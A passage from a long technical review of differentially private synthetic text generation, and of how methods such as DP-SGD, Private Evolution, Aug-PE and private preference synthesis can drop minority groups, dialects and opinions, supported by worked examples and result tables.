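Classifiers trained on these texts lost more accuracy when they had to make finer distinctions. Accuracy in predicting the cause of death was 87 to 88 percent without privacy and 84 to 87 percent at ε = 1. When classifiers had to choose among 227 book genres, it fell from between 31 and 40 percent to about 10 percent. Çano and Habernal did not compare social groups, so their results don't show that minorities lose more. But if private text preserves broad categories and drops details, a group will lose more when its needs appear mainly in those details.

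### Fewer facts and fewer stereotypes

A generator that learns less from its data may also learn less prejudice, or it may keep prejudices that further training would have weakened. Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) found signs of the second effect in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to complete matched sentences about men and women, and scored the completions for toxicity (abusive or hateful language). Completions about women scored 0.016 higher than those about men after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.052 higher after private fine-tuning at ε = 3, and 0.087 higher at ε = 20.

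Srivastava and colleagues argue that DP-SGD slows learning from less common patterns, such as sentences that contradict a stereotype. But the gap was largest at ε = 20, where the noise is weakest, so noise isn't a simple explanation. Srivastava's team also trained every model with batches of 16 texts. Small batches are a poor choice for private training because fewer texts share the same noise. Liu's team used batches 16 times larger for private training than for ordinary training.

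A test of racial and religious stereotypes suggests that private training may simply have changed the model less than ordinary training did, without adding bias. Before fine-tuning, the model preferred a stereotypical sentence to its opposite 60.2 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 57.3 percent, while private fine-tuning at ε = 3 left it almost unchanged at 60.1 percent.

Applying privacy from the start of training can instead reduce a model's preference for stereotypes. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) examined VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with DP-SGD at ε = 2. On one set of 1,508 sentence pairs, it preferred the stereotypical sentence 58 percent of the time, compared with 63 and 64 percent for two similar models trained without privacy. Results for text that the models wrote were mixed. On multiple-choice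 questions and most of the tables, all three models did little better than guessing, so those tests could not detect a difference.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that 43 percent of VaultGemma's claims about AI topics were correct, compared with 52 percent for one of the same non-private models. Private training may have weakened the model's learned associations in general, both facts and stereotypes. The evidence for this explanation comes from a single private model, and the non-private models also differed from it in size or training data.

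### Health notes by race and sex

The most direct test of what happens to groups is in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, by Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on notes from a Boston hospital, using control codes for diagnosis, sex and ethnic group. They then trained classifiers on about 28,000 synthetic notes to recognize ten common diagnoses, and tested them on about 7,500 real notes. For comparison, they also generated notes without fine-tuning, by showing a larger model a few real notes as examples.

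The first results column gives the F1 score, averaged over the ten diagnoses. F1 combines the share of true cases the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The other columns give the largest gap, in percentage points, between any two groups in the share of true cases found.

| Training notes | F1 score | Gap by race or ethnicity | Gap by sex |
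|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.67 | 20 | 4 |
| Synthetic, fine-tuned without privacy | 0.61 | 23 | 2 |
| Synthetic, from examples, without privacy | 0.47 | 29 | 4 |
| Synthetic, fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 0.40 | 30 | 4 |

The racial gap was ten points larger with the private synthetic notes than with the real ones. Switching to synthetic notes without privacy added three points, and adding privacy added the other seven. A second measure, which adds up how far each racial group's rate of missed diagnoses is from the overall rate, rose from 0.35 with real notes to 0.39 with non-private synthetic notes and 0.53 with private ones. The gap between men and women barely changed.

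The notes generated from examples had no privacy protection but produced almost as large a racial gap as the DP-SGD notes, so the gap alone is not evidence that DP-SGD clipped the notes about minority patients. In all four rows, the gap is larger where the F1 score is lower. Worse training data may therefore widen the gap whatever the cause, including privacy noise.

This may happen because privacy makes rarer diagnoses harder to recognize. When the classifiers had to recognize only the three most common diagnoses, privacy lowered the F1 score from 0.87 to 0.85. With ten diagnoses, it lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.40. If so, the score would fall more for a racial group whose members more often have one of the less common diagnoses, even if doctors wrote about everyone in the same way. Ramesh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

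The gap probably did widen, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The team included only groups with more than 100 test notes, so the smallest minorities are missing. If a group has 100 true diagnoses and the classifier finds 60 of them, chance alone gives that 60% rate a standard error of about five percentage points. The published margins are much narrower because they reflect only differences among three training runs on the same data. Measuring the gap between the two most extreme groups also exaggerates it. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single gap because every classifier was tested on the same patients. The measures don't show which groups lost most, and comparing several racial groups tends to produce a larger gap than comparing two sexes.

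The same team also tested classifiers that sorted notes from a county's child protective services into five types, such as investigations and calls. Their F1 score was 0.86 after training on real notes, 0.80 on synthetic notes from a generator trained without differential privacy, and 0.69 on synthetic notes from one trained with it at ε = 8. A case often involves several people, so a note can't be assigned a single race or sex, and the team did not compare groups.

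*SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text and again reports that racial fairness was worst with private notes, while fairness between the sexes was about equal. Its fairness figures for the real and fine-tuned synthetic notes match the 2024 figures exactly. Both sets of figures describe the same experiment, so the 2025 paper does not independently confirm the earlier result.

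The toolkit paper adds a test on 1,268 European court cases, in which a classifier had to identify the country. When the classifier was trained on private synthetic text at ε = 8 instead of non-private synthetic text, its accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 percent, but its F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.54. A gap this large usually means that a classifier recognizes the common categories but fails on the rare ones, which here would be countries with few cases.

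## Synthetic text chosen by noisy votes or frequency

DP-SGD takes a lot of computation and needs access to a language model's parameters, which companies often keep secret. An organization can avoid both problems by asking a public model to write candidate texts and using the private texts only to choose among them. This creates a new risk for small groups, whose texts may be too few or too spread out for any candidate that resembles them to be chosen.

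### Private Evolution and Aug-PE

*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for images and called it Private Evolution. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text as Aug-PE.

To imitate a private collection of restaurant reviews, the program first prompts a public model to write candidate reviews. An embedding model turns every private review and every candidate into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. The program finds the candidate nearest to each private review and gives it one vote. It adds random noise to each candidate's total, drops the candidates with low totals, and prompts the public model to rephrase the others. It then repeats the vote with the new versions, typically for ten or twenty rounds.

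Running T rounds, each with noise of standard deviation σ, gives the same protection as running one round with noise of standard deviation σ/√T. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the organization doesn't have to trust the company that runs the public model, because the model never receives the private texts.

Private Evolution discards candidates whose vote totals fall below a cut-off, then draws at random from the rest, favoring those with more votes. Random draws often pick the same text several times, so Aug-PE normally keeps the candidates with the most votes instead.

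### A dialect that loses the vote

Suppose an organization has 10,000 private texts, 100 of them in a minority dialect. The public model has written 20 candidates in the dialect and 200 in standard English. If each text's vote goes to a candidate in its own variety, and the votes spread evenly, each dialect candidate gets five votes and each standard one gets about 50. A cut-off of 10 votes removes every dialect candidate. In the next round, the program still counts the 100 dialect texts, but their votes go to candidates in standard English.

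Noise can lift some of the dialect candidates above a fixed cut-off. In some of their experiments, Lin and colleagues combined a cut-off of 10 votes with noise of about seven votes, which over five rounds gives an ε of about 1.2. A candidate with five votes then has a 24 percent chance of passing, so about five of the 20 would get through. Those five would share all 100 dialect votes in the next round, and the dialect could recover. If the program instead ranks the candidates and keeps the top half, a candidate needs about 50 votes, and noise of this size practically never adds 45.

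The result also depends on how many candidates divide the dialect's votes. The table keeps the same noise and the same 200 standard candidates.

| Dialect candidates | Votes for each | Chance of passing a cut-off of 10 | Chance of ranking in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 24% | Almost none |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | Almost none |
| 5 | 20 | 92% | Almost none |
| 2 | 50 | Over 99% | About 50% |

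Using fewer, broader candidates keeps the dialect in the data but loses detail. With two candidates, each has to represent 50 texts, and most of what the dialect's speakers write about is missing unless later rephrasing happens to restore it. Lowering the cut-off would also help keep the dialect, but it would let in more text that resembles nothing in the private collection. A candidate with no votes passes a cut-off of 10 about 8 percent of the time and a cut-off of 5 about 24 percent of the time.

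Real votes are less even than this, so a few dialect candidates might collect enough to stay. But the example also assumes that the embedding model separates the dialect from standard English. If the embeddings mainly reflect topic, a dialect text about football may be closest to a standard-English candidate about football, and the dialect candidates lose that vote before the program adds noise.

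### How a group of 30 percent can disappear

Even a sizable minority can lose out this way. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) gives an example without any noise. The private data form two distant clusters, with 70 percent of the records in one and 30 percent in the other, and the program has to produce three synthetic records. It starts with the ideal set, two from the majority and one from the minority, and makes two variants of each. Each majority variant gets 17.5 percent of the votes and each minority variant gets 15 percent, so the top three all come from the majority.

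Drawing three records at random would miss the minority 34 percent of the time. If rephrasing can't move a text from one cluster to the other, the loss is permanent, and the minority has a more than 98 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A larger collection makes random draws much safer. In 2,000 draws, a group with 1 percent of the votes would get about 20 records and would almost never vanish by chance. Under ranking, a larger collection does not help if the minority's candidates still get fewer votes each.

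McMillan and colleagues propose choosing a set of candidates that lies close to as many of the votes as possible. A near-duplicate of a candidate already in the set adds little, so isolated candidates have a better chance of being chosen. They prove that this method reaches every well-separated cluster if some candidate starts near it and the cluster is large enough. The required size includes a term of 8n/m, where n is the number of private texts and m is the maximum number of synthetic ones. In the dialect example this term alone is 364, so the proof does not cover a group of 100.

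They tested the method on medical abstracts and Reddit conversations and measured recall, the share of real texts that closely resemble a synthetic one. Random selection had the lowest recall. The new method did about as well as ranking, and better when privacy protection was weak. The tests did not compare groups of writers.

### The limits of the public model

Voting can't select a text that the public model never writes. Lin and colleagues used a model trained on everyday photographs to imitate microscope images of lymph nodes. At ε = 10, a classifier trained on the result detected cancer with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for an earlier method that trained the generator on the private images. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) reports that Private Evolution performs far worse than such methods when the private data differ greatly from what the public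 model learned.

Xie and colleagues found the same with text, using synthetic medical abstracts to train a small model to predict the next word. At ε = 1, the model's accuracy was 24.3 percent with abstracts that GPT-2 wrote and Aug-PE selected, and 27.2 percent with abstracts from a GPT-2 fine-tuned with DP-SGD. When GPT-3.5 wrote the abstracts, accuracy with Aug-PE was 30.1 percent. Voting may likewise serve a dialect better than DP-SGD if the public model writes it well, and worse if it doesn't.

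Voting sometimes improves accuracy very little. GPT-3.5's abstracts gave an accuracy of 29.7 percent before any voting, and voting without noise raised this only to 30.4 percent. The gain was larger for reviews of machine-learning papers, where accuracy in recognizing the topic rose from 34 to 45 percent. When the gain is small, the synthetic texts are close to what the public model would have written without the votes, and a minority group's writing is represented by the public model's imitation of it.

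Both methods can hold a separate vote for each label, such as a star rating, without additional privacy loss. If dialect were a label, its speakers would keep their share of the output. But with five votes per candidate and noise of seven, the choice among dialect candidates would be close to random. Xie and colleagues removed from their training data any combination of topic and recommendation with fewer than 50 paper reviews, so their results don't show what happens to the smallest categories.

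*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) avoids competition between private texts. For each selected text, the method writes several versions that are more abstract, picks one using noisy similarity scores, and rephrases it. A rare text can therefore influence the output even if no other private text resembles it.

The method's weakness is that its privacy guarantee covers only the choice among versions already derived from the private text. For Ma and Rajtmajer's 8,948 Reddit posts at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8, while the scores range only from 0 to 1, so the choice is almost random. Nearly everything the output reveals about a post therefore comes through the unprotected versions. Ma and Rajtmajer also filter out personal details and close copies, and report that attacks to identify which texts were in the data did little better than guessing.

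### Apple's signals from users' devices

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes two ways Apple learns from people who have agreed to share device analytics. The first concerns Genmoji, which draws an emoji from a written prompt. Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a fragment of a prompt, and the devices sometimes send a random answer. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it, and says that it doesn't discover rare or unique prompts.

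The second method is for longer texts and closely resembles Private Evolution. Apple generates synthetic emails on many topics and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of the user's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which is closest. Apple learns which synthetic emails the devices choose most often, but not what any one device chose. It can use the most frequently chosen emails to train or test models, or create variations of them for another round, for example by replacing tennis with soccer. When Apple published the account, it was using this method in test versions of its software.

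Apple aims to cover the most common topics, so rare topics drop out by design. The threshold for prompts is a number of people rather than a share of users. If it were 300, a group with a million participating members would need only 0.03 percent of them to use the same term, while a group with 1,000 would need 30 percent. Apple's privacy page also describes the sharing as opt-in, so a group whose members mostly decline has fewer votes even before noise is added. Apple gives no results by language or dialect.

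### A method that avoids infrequent texts

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* goes further and treats excluding unusual texts as an extra form of protection. Differential privacy allows a synthetic text to resemble a rare private one by chance, which the private text's writer may not expect or want. The method, published in September 2026, tries to prevent such resemblances. It counts a text as infrequent if fewer than 100 texts in the collection, including itself, lie within a set distance of it.

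The method sorts the embeddings of users' texts into small regions, and a random sample of users report which region their text falls in. It discards regions with too few reports, averages the embeddings in each remaining region, and adds noise to each average. A separate model then turns the noisy averages back into text. The dialect's 100 texts would count as frequent only if they all lay within the set distance of one another.

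The paper tests the method on four collections. Here, recall is the share of real texts that have a synthetic text nearby. The ranges cover ε = 4, 8 and 16, plus a version without noise.

| Collection | Infrequent texts | Recall, frequent texts only | Recall, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaylorAI (user queries) | 66% | 0.92–0.97 | 0.33–0.41 |
| Instructions-2M (instructions and prompts) | 90% | 0.32–0.39 | 0.03–0.04 |
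| LMSYS Chat (chatbot queries) | 70% | 0.74–0.86 | 0.22–0.28 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 20% | 0.96–1.00 | 0.77–0.86 |

For Instructions-2M, a collection of 2.3 million texts, recall (the share of real texts that the synthetic texts come close to) is only 3 or 4 percent. In one test at ε = 8, only 89 regions of the collection had enough reports. Recall was still 4 percent without noise, so the frequency rule must account for most of the loss. Rephrasing each synthetic text several times raises recall among frequent texts to between 71 and 79 percent, but these texts make up only a tenth of the collection, so this covers about 8 percent of it.

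Aug-PE produced texts close to infrequent ones more often, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The paper counts this as weaker protection, but it is an advantage for someone who wants unusual texts in the training data. The paper reports recall against all texts only for its own method, so it does not show how large that advantage is.

### Rare texts and rare groups

These results, like those of Sun and colleagues' audit, concern rare texts rather than minority groups. A speaker of a minority dialect may write a common message such as "running late, start without me", and a speaker of the majority dialect may write a rare text about an obscure hobby.

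Suppose 20 of the minority's 100 texts and 990 of the majority's 9,900 are unusual. A method that removes every unusual text removes 20 percent of the minority's texts and 10 percent of the majority's. The minority's share falls from 1 percent to 0.89 percent, even though 98 percent of the removed texts come from the majority. If both groups wrote unusual texts at the same rate, the minority's share would not change, but the minority could still lose the texts that distinguish it, such as those with dialect spellings or references to local customs.

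To link the two, researchers would need to know which group wrote each text, or at least which dialect it is in. They could then measure what share of each group's texts falls below the frequency threshold, and what share has a synthetic text nearby. Repeating the measurement without the noise, and again without the threshold, would separate their effects. The 2026 paper can't provide this evidence, because it has no information about groups of writers and removed non-English texts before testing.

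Such a study would have to compare texts of similar length. In the paper's four collections, the share of infrequent texts falls steadily as average length rises, from 90 percent at 31 tokens to 20 percent at 192. A group that tends to write short messages might lose more of its texts for that reason alone. The researchers would also have to count people, not only texts. The LMSYS collection contains about seven queries for every internet address, so a few prolific users could make a topic look common.

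Finally, they would have to examine the nearby synthetic texts. If the synthetic text nearest to a dialect text has the same meaning but is in standard English, the original counts as covered in the recall measure, even though the dialect is gone. Assessing how much of the dialect remains would require readers who know it or a classifier tested on it.

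## Opinions, dialects and values in models trained on synthetic text

Companies train chatbots to give answers people want, using users' requests and people's choices between possible answers. Both can reveal private information, so a company may replace them with synthetic versions. This could affect the values a model learns as well as its accuracy. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's users write in a minority dialect and prefer to settle family disputes through relatives rather than in court. A private generator may lose most of what is distinctive about their requests, and the public model it is built on may substitute generic or stereotyped details. A new model trained on the resulting data may then answer these users in standard English and advise them to see a lawyer.

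The ContinuousBench study showed that private generators lose uncommon facts, and other work shows that public models often describe groups inaccurately. A private generator may therefore replace a group's lost opinions with the public model's version of them, and a new model may then learn that version, but both of these steps are still inferences.

### Private synthetic requests

The main method for replacing users' requests with synthetic ones comes from *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). It protects users from the company's own annotators and from outsiders who might extract training data from the finished model. In 12,472 requests that people had typed into a public chatbot site, GPT-3.5 flagged more than 6,000 names, places, employers and similar details. The researchers checked samples of these by hand and judged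 21 to 41 percent sensitive, depending on the type of detail.

Yu's team fine-tuned a language model on 180,000 real requests with a variant of DP-SGD and had it write a million synthetic ones. They sorted the synthetic requests into 1,000 clusters, gave one vote to the cluster nearest each real request, and added noise with a standard deviation of 10 votes to each total. Then they drew synthetic requests from the clusters in proportion to the noisy totals. Clusters averaged 180 votes, so the noise had little effect. The resampling used almost none of the privacy budget.

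GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer to each request, and the team trained a model with seven billion parameters on the pairs. GPT-4 judged this model's answers to 800 real requests against those of a baseline model trained on requests from public research datasets.

| Training requests | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Real, no privacy | 68.9% |
| Real, private training at ε = 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.94, no resampling | 62.7% |
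| Synthetic, ε = 2.91, resampled | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98, resampled | 67.8% |

The best synthetic requests were almost as useful as real ones. Training on them also worked better than private training on the real requests, probably because private training had to protect GPT-3.5's long answers too.

In the resampling step, selecting 180,000 requests in the target proportions set by the noisy votes took about 574,000 synthetic requests from the private generator at ε ≈ 6, and 743,000 under the stricter privacy of ε ≈ 3. At least one kind of request was therefore about three times rarer in the generator's output than in the target proportions at ε ≈ 6, and about four times rarer at ε ≈ 3.

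Resampling can correct such a shortage. A minority that sends 1 percent of the real requests should get 1,800 of the 180,000 synthetic ones, so at least 1,800 of the million requests the generator writes have to resemble that minority's. But if the clusters reflect only topic, resampling will restore the number of requests about family disputes without restoring the dialect.

Yu and colleagues did not measure results for any group. A minority that sends 1 percent of requests would account for about eight of the 800 test requests. If the model lost all eight comparisons, its overall score would fall by only about 0.7 points. The researchers also removed all conversations in languages other than English, about a fifth of the total, before any private training, so speakers of those languages were lost to data cleaning rather than privacy noise.

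The experiment also provides little evidence about values, because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers to both the real and the synthetic requests. A second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores a chatbot's answers and the chatbot learns to score higher. Synthetic requests again worked about as well as real ones, but the experiment used a ready-made reward model trained on public ratings.

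### Private preferences

People's choices between answers can reveal their political views or group membership, and newer methods protect these choices too. The methods differ mainly in which stage of training uses the private data, according to *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026). Some, such as the one in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), train the reward model privately and then use it without further privacy protection. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that protecting each choice separately is not enough when one person makes many.

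Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the choice, on the assumption that the request and both answers are public. The obvious way to hide a choice is to reverse it at random, which at ε = 1 means reversing 27 percent of them. This biases training towards indifference. Their method, PrivDPO, instead adds a random amount that averages zero. Its standard deviation, on a scale where reversing a choice changes the value by 1, is

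√(e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)

or 0.96 at ε = 1. Averaged over 10,000 choices, the noise is about one percentage point. For a small group that made 100 choices, it is almost ten. The method worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but its main quality measures are averages over all test examples.

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, present DPPrefSyn, the first private generator of complete preference data. It groups people's choices into clusters that seem to reflect similar tastes and privately trains a small reward model for each cluster. A language model then writes several answers to each request in a public dataset. For each request, DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, favoring larger ones, and records the answer that cluster's reward model scores highest as preferred to the one it scores lowest.

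At ε = 2, a model trained on this synthetic data won 56 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, while a model trained on the real data won 37 percent. Part of that gain probably comes from the language model that wrote the new answers, because noisy copies of people's preferences should not be better than the originals.

Modelling several kinds of taste is better for minorities than modelling one, and Gao and Yang found that it also improved overall results. But the program discards clusters with too few choices, so a small group with unusual preferences could lose its cluster. Public requests may also leave out questions that only the minority asks. The clusters depend only on the choices, not on who made them, so a minority that mostly shares the majority's tastes would lose little.

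### When one model learns everyone's preferences

A minority's preferences can also vanish without any privacy noise. Reward models usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose response A recommends a lawyer and response B recommends talking to relatives. Four in five majority users, who make up 90 percent of all users, prefer A, while four in five minority users prefer B. Overall, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the choices, so a single reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(74/26), or about 1.05. Its prediction of how often users choose A is off by 6 percentage points for the majority and 54 for the minority, and a chatbot trained to maximize this reward will recommend a lawyer to everyone.

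A perfectly faithful synthetic dataset would contain the same 74 percent and lead to the same result. To avoid that result, the developer needs some indication of which users prefer what, but a user's group may be the kind of information the company wants to protect.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to help measure how often groups differ this sharply. It links the ratings of 1,500 people to detailed profiles, includes samples that match the British and American censuses, and focuses on topics where values and cultures clash. All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, which limits what the dataset can show about other languages.

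*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds that existing ways of collecting preferences can't learn certain preferences at all, and introduces a dataset, Community Alignment, to address this. One reason is that people can choose only among the answers they are shown. If both answers recommend a lawyer, nobody can express a preference for turning to relatives. The same limit applies to DPPrefSyn, where a language model writes every candidate answer.

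### How language models speak for groups

If private training loses a group's own words, the way the public model portrays that group matters more. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people in the United States. The researchers asked the models to answer as members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, and collected 100 free-text answers per group. They also asked members of these groups to answer as themselves, and outsiders to answer as if they were members.

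For some groups, the models sounded more like the outsiders. When asked what life is like for the group, they did so for White people in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models), for people with impaired vision in 18, and for non-binary people in 16. On political questions, they did so for non-binary people in 32 of 48 comparisons but for White people in only 15. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as someone with impaired vision, it talked about not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

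The comparisons reuse the same answers, so they are not independent tests. The result for White people shows that a group's size alone does not explain misportrayal. Wang and colleagues suggest that it happens when most texts that name a group come from outsiders. White people rarely mention their own race, and people with impaired vision are often discussed by others.

For nearly every group, the models also gave less varied answers than real members did. GPT-4's 100 answers typically fell into only three of the five categories used to sort them. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, made the answers nonsensical before they became as varied as people's. Using typical names instead of labels such as "Black man" often made answers for Black men and women more realistic, but helped less with answers for White men and women.

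Wang and colleagues expect both problems to persist while models learn mainly by predicting web text, but make no such claim about models trained on text linked to its author's identity. A private generator with control codes for ethnic group is close to this exception. It could learn how members of the group write if the privacy noise is weak, but if the noise hides the link between text and identity, the generator may have only the public model's version to draw on. Çano and Habernal found less variety under stronger privacy, which could add to the flattening.

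### Simulated survey respondents

Other researchers have had more success using models to simulate survey answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that Argyle and colleagues reproduced the distribution of opinions in a US election survey by giving GPT-3 short descriptions of voters. A later team gave a model two-hour interviews with people, and it predicted their answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as they repeated those answers themselves. The same review cites evidence that simulated answers vary too little and lean towards the views of younger, liberal people in rich Western countries.

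Accuracy also differs between groups within a country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that, in Singapore, simulations were more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas. Chinese people are the majority there but Christians are a minority, so group size can't be the whole explanation. *Synthia* (2025) built its personas from real people's social media posts and reports more even accuracy across groups than a comparison method achieved. It also notes that groups with polarized opinions are harder to simulate than groups whose members mostly agree.

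The most recent large test, by Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, covered 16 models, including current ones. Each model estimated what percentage of a population would choose each answer. The team expressed a model's accuracy as a number of real respondents:

r = V / G

Here V is the variance of one randomly chosen person's answer, and G is the model's average squared error. A model worth 25 respondents is as accurate, on average, as a survey of 25 random people. The table also shows the corresponding typical error for a question on which people split 60 to 40.

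| Estimate | Worth in respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, older surveys | 23 | 10 points |
| Best model, populations with little presence online | 13–17 | 12–14 points |
| US subgroup, overall poll result used unchanged | 15 | 13 points |
| US subgroup, strongest model alone | 27 | 9 points |
| US subgroup, strongest model given the overall result | 163 | 4 points |

The second row covers African and Latin American surveys and a collection of global opinion questions. The last row is encouraging because it suggests that if synthetic data preserve the overall result but lose a subgroup's opinions, a good public model might reconstruct much of what is missing. However, the figure is an average over twenty American subgroups, many of them defined by party, ideology or vote, which models' training data cover extensively. The reconstruction could be much less accurate for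 a small ethnic minority.

Comparing several models would not reliably reveal such errors. On the older surveys, all 16 models combined provided only as much information as 25 respondents. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Two companies that synthesize data with different public models could therefore make the same mistake about a minority, and their agreement would look like evidence that both were right.

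### Repeated training on synthetic text

Synthetic text can end up in the training data of later models, which then generate more of it. This can cause model collapse, which Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) describe in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* as a progressive loss of low-probability events. Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in 2023.

Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose a dialect phrase appears in five of 10,000 texts. A model trained on those texts writes 10,000 new ones, in which each phrase is, on average, as common as before. Each later model trains only on the previous model's texts, so a phrase that disappears can't return. The dialect phrase has a 0.7 percent chance of being gone after one generation, 21 percent after five and 42 percent after ten.

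Proskurina and colleagues cite several studies in which keeping enough human text in the training data prevented or reduced collapse. People who receive only private synthetic data can't add the original texts back. They can add public human text, which should keep the language varied, but that text may not contain the minority's own requests and opinions.

Proskurina's team also tested whether training a model repeatedly on its own output makes bias worse. They trained a small model on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times. In the version shown here, the model wrote new biographies by continuing the opening words of real ones. The gap score measures how differently the model recognizes the professions of men and women. The bias score comes from a separate test of social bias, and the last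 column is from a standard test of general knowledge.

| Training round | Gap score | Bias score | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 0.51 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 0.65 | 42% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 0.83 | 36% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1.02 | 32% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before the usual signs of collapse appear. Results from the first round support this, and that round is the most relevant here because data synthesized for privacy often pass through only one generation. The later rounds are less clear, since general knowledge also fell. The team's main evidence that the model was not collapsing is its improving ability to predict text. This evidence is also weak, because they measured that ability on the synthetic text used in each round's training, which may simply have become easier to predict.

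When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth, when the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. The study used one small model, compared men with women, and added no privacy protection, so it supports the idea that repeated training makes distortion worse but does not show how repeated training affects minorities.

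### An experiment on the whole chain

No published study appears to have varied the privacy level and then measured a group's opinions or dialect in the trained model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov came closest on dialect, but their models only labelled tweets, with help from added emojis. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, found that private fine-tuning can increase bias against protected groups, depending on the dataset and ε. They measured how well models separate positive from negative examples, which doesn't show what a group believes.

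Tests of stereotypes leave the same gap, because a model can be neutral about stereotypes and still be unable to describe what members of a group want. In one test by Tenorio and colleagues, which used sentences linking men and women to occupations, the privately trained VaultGemma chose the stereotypical version 50 percent of the time, the neutral score, compared with 59 and 62 percent for two ordinary models.

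A direct experiment would need texts and choices linked to people's backgrounds, as in PRISM, with some members of each group held out for testing. Researchers would train copies of one model on the real data, on synthetic data without privacy noise, and on synthetic data at several values of ε. They would train a final copy on text from the public model, which had seen none of the private data. Each copy would then predict the held-out people's choices and write replies in their dialects, and speakers of those dialects would judge the replies.

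The last copy shows what the public model supplies by itself, so researchers could calculate how far a group's opinions had moved towards it:

replacement = (x_real − x) / (x_real − x_public)

Here x is the tested copy's estimate of the share of the minority that would prefer relatives to a lawyer. The other two terms are the estimates from the copies trained on real data and on the public model's text. Suppose these are 60 and 40 percent. If the copy trained on noise-free synthetic data gives 55 percent, synthesis has removed a quarter of the difference. If the copy at ε = 10 gives 45 percent, three quarters of the difference is gone, and privacy accounts for the additional half. The same calculation for the majority would show whether the minority lost more. Repeating it with a majority sample cut to the minority's size would show whether the cause was the small number of texts or their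 content.

PRISM is too small to measure a small minority group's opinions precisely. A group that made up 4 percent of its participants would have 60 members, and the margin of error for their opinions would be about 12 points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 400 held-out members.

The researchers should also check predictions about individuals. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) does this for simulated votes, comparing predictions with reported votes both for each person and in total for each racial or ethnic group. A model could correctly predict that 60 percent of a minority prefers relatives but be wrong about which members do. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) proposes measures for a related problem, in which simulated people vary too little or give combinations of answers that real people don't.

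## Methods that keep small groups in the data

An organization can do a lot for small groups while still protecting privacy. It can change how much detail it publishes, prepare the data differently, let outsiders check results against the real records, or ask the groups what they need. Each option has drawbacks, sometimes for the small group itself.

### More detail for larger groups

The 2020 redistricting data have only six racial categories and their combinations. The Census Bureau also published tables on about 1,500 detailed groups, such as Hungarians, Salvadorans and members of the Navajo Nation. The algorithm behind these tables, described in *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025), provides more detail on age and sex for larger groups and only a total for the smallest.

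The algorithm first adds noise to a group's total in an area, using a tenth of the privacy budget. The Bureau never publishes this noisy total, but the algorithm uses it to decide how many age categories the group's table will have. The total has to be noisy because the choice of table also reveals information. If the total were exact, one person could move the group to a more detailed table. The algorithm then counts the people in each combination of sex and age and adds fresh noise to every count.

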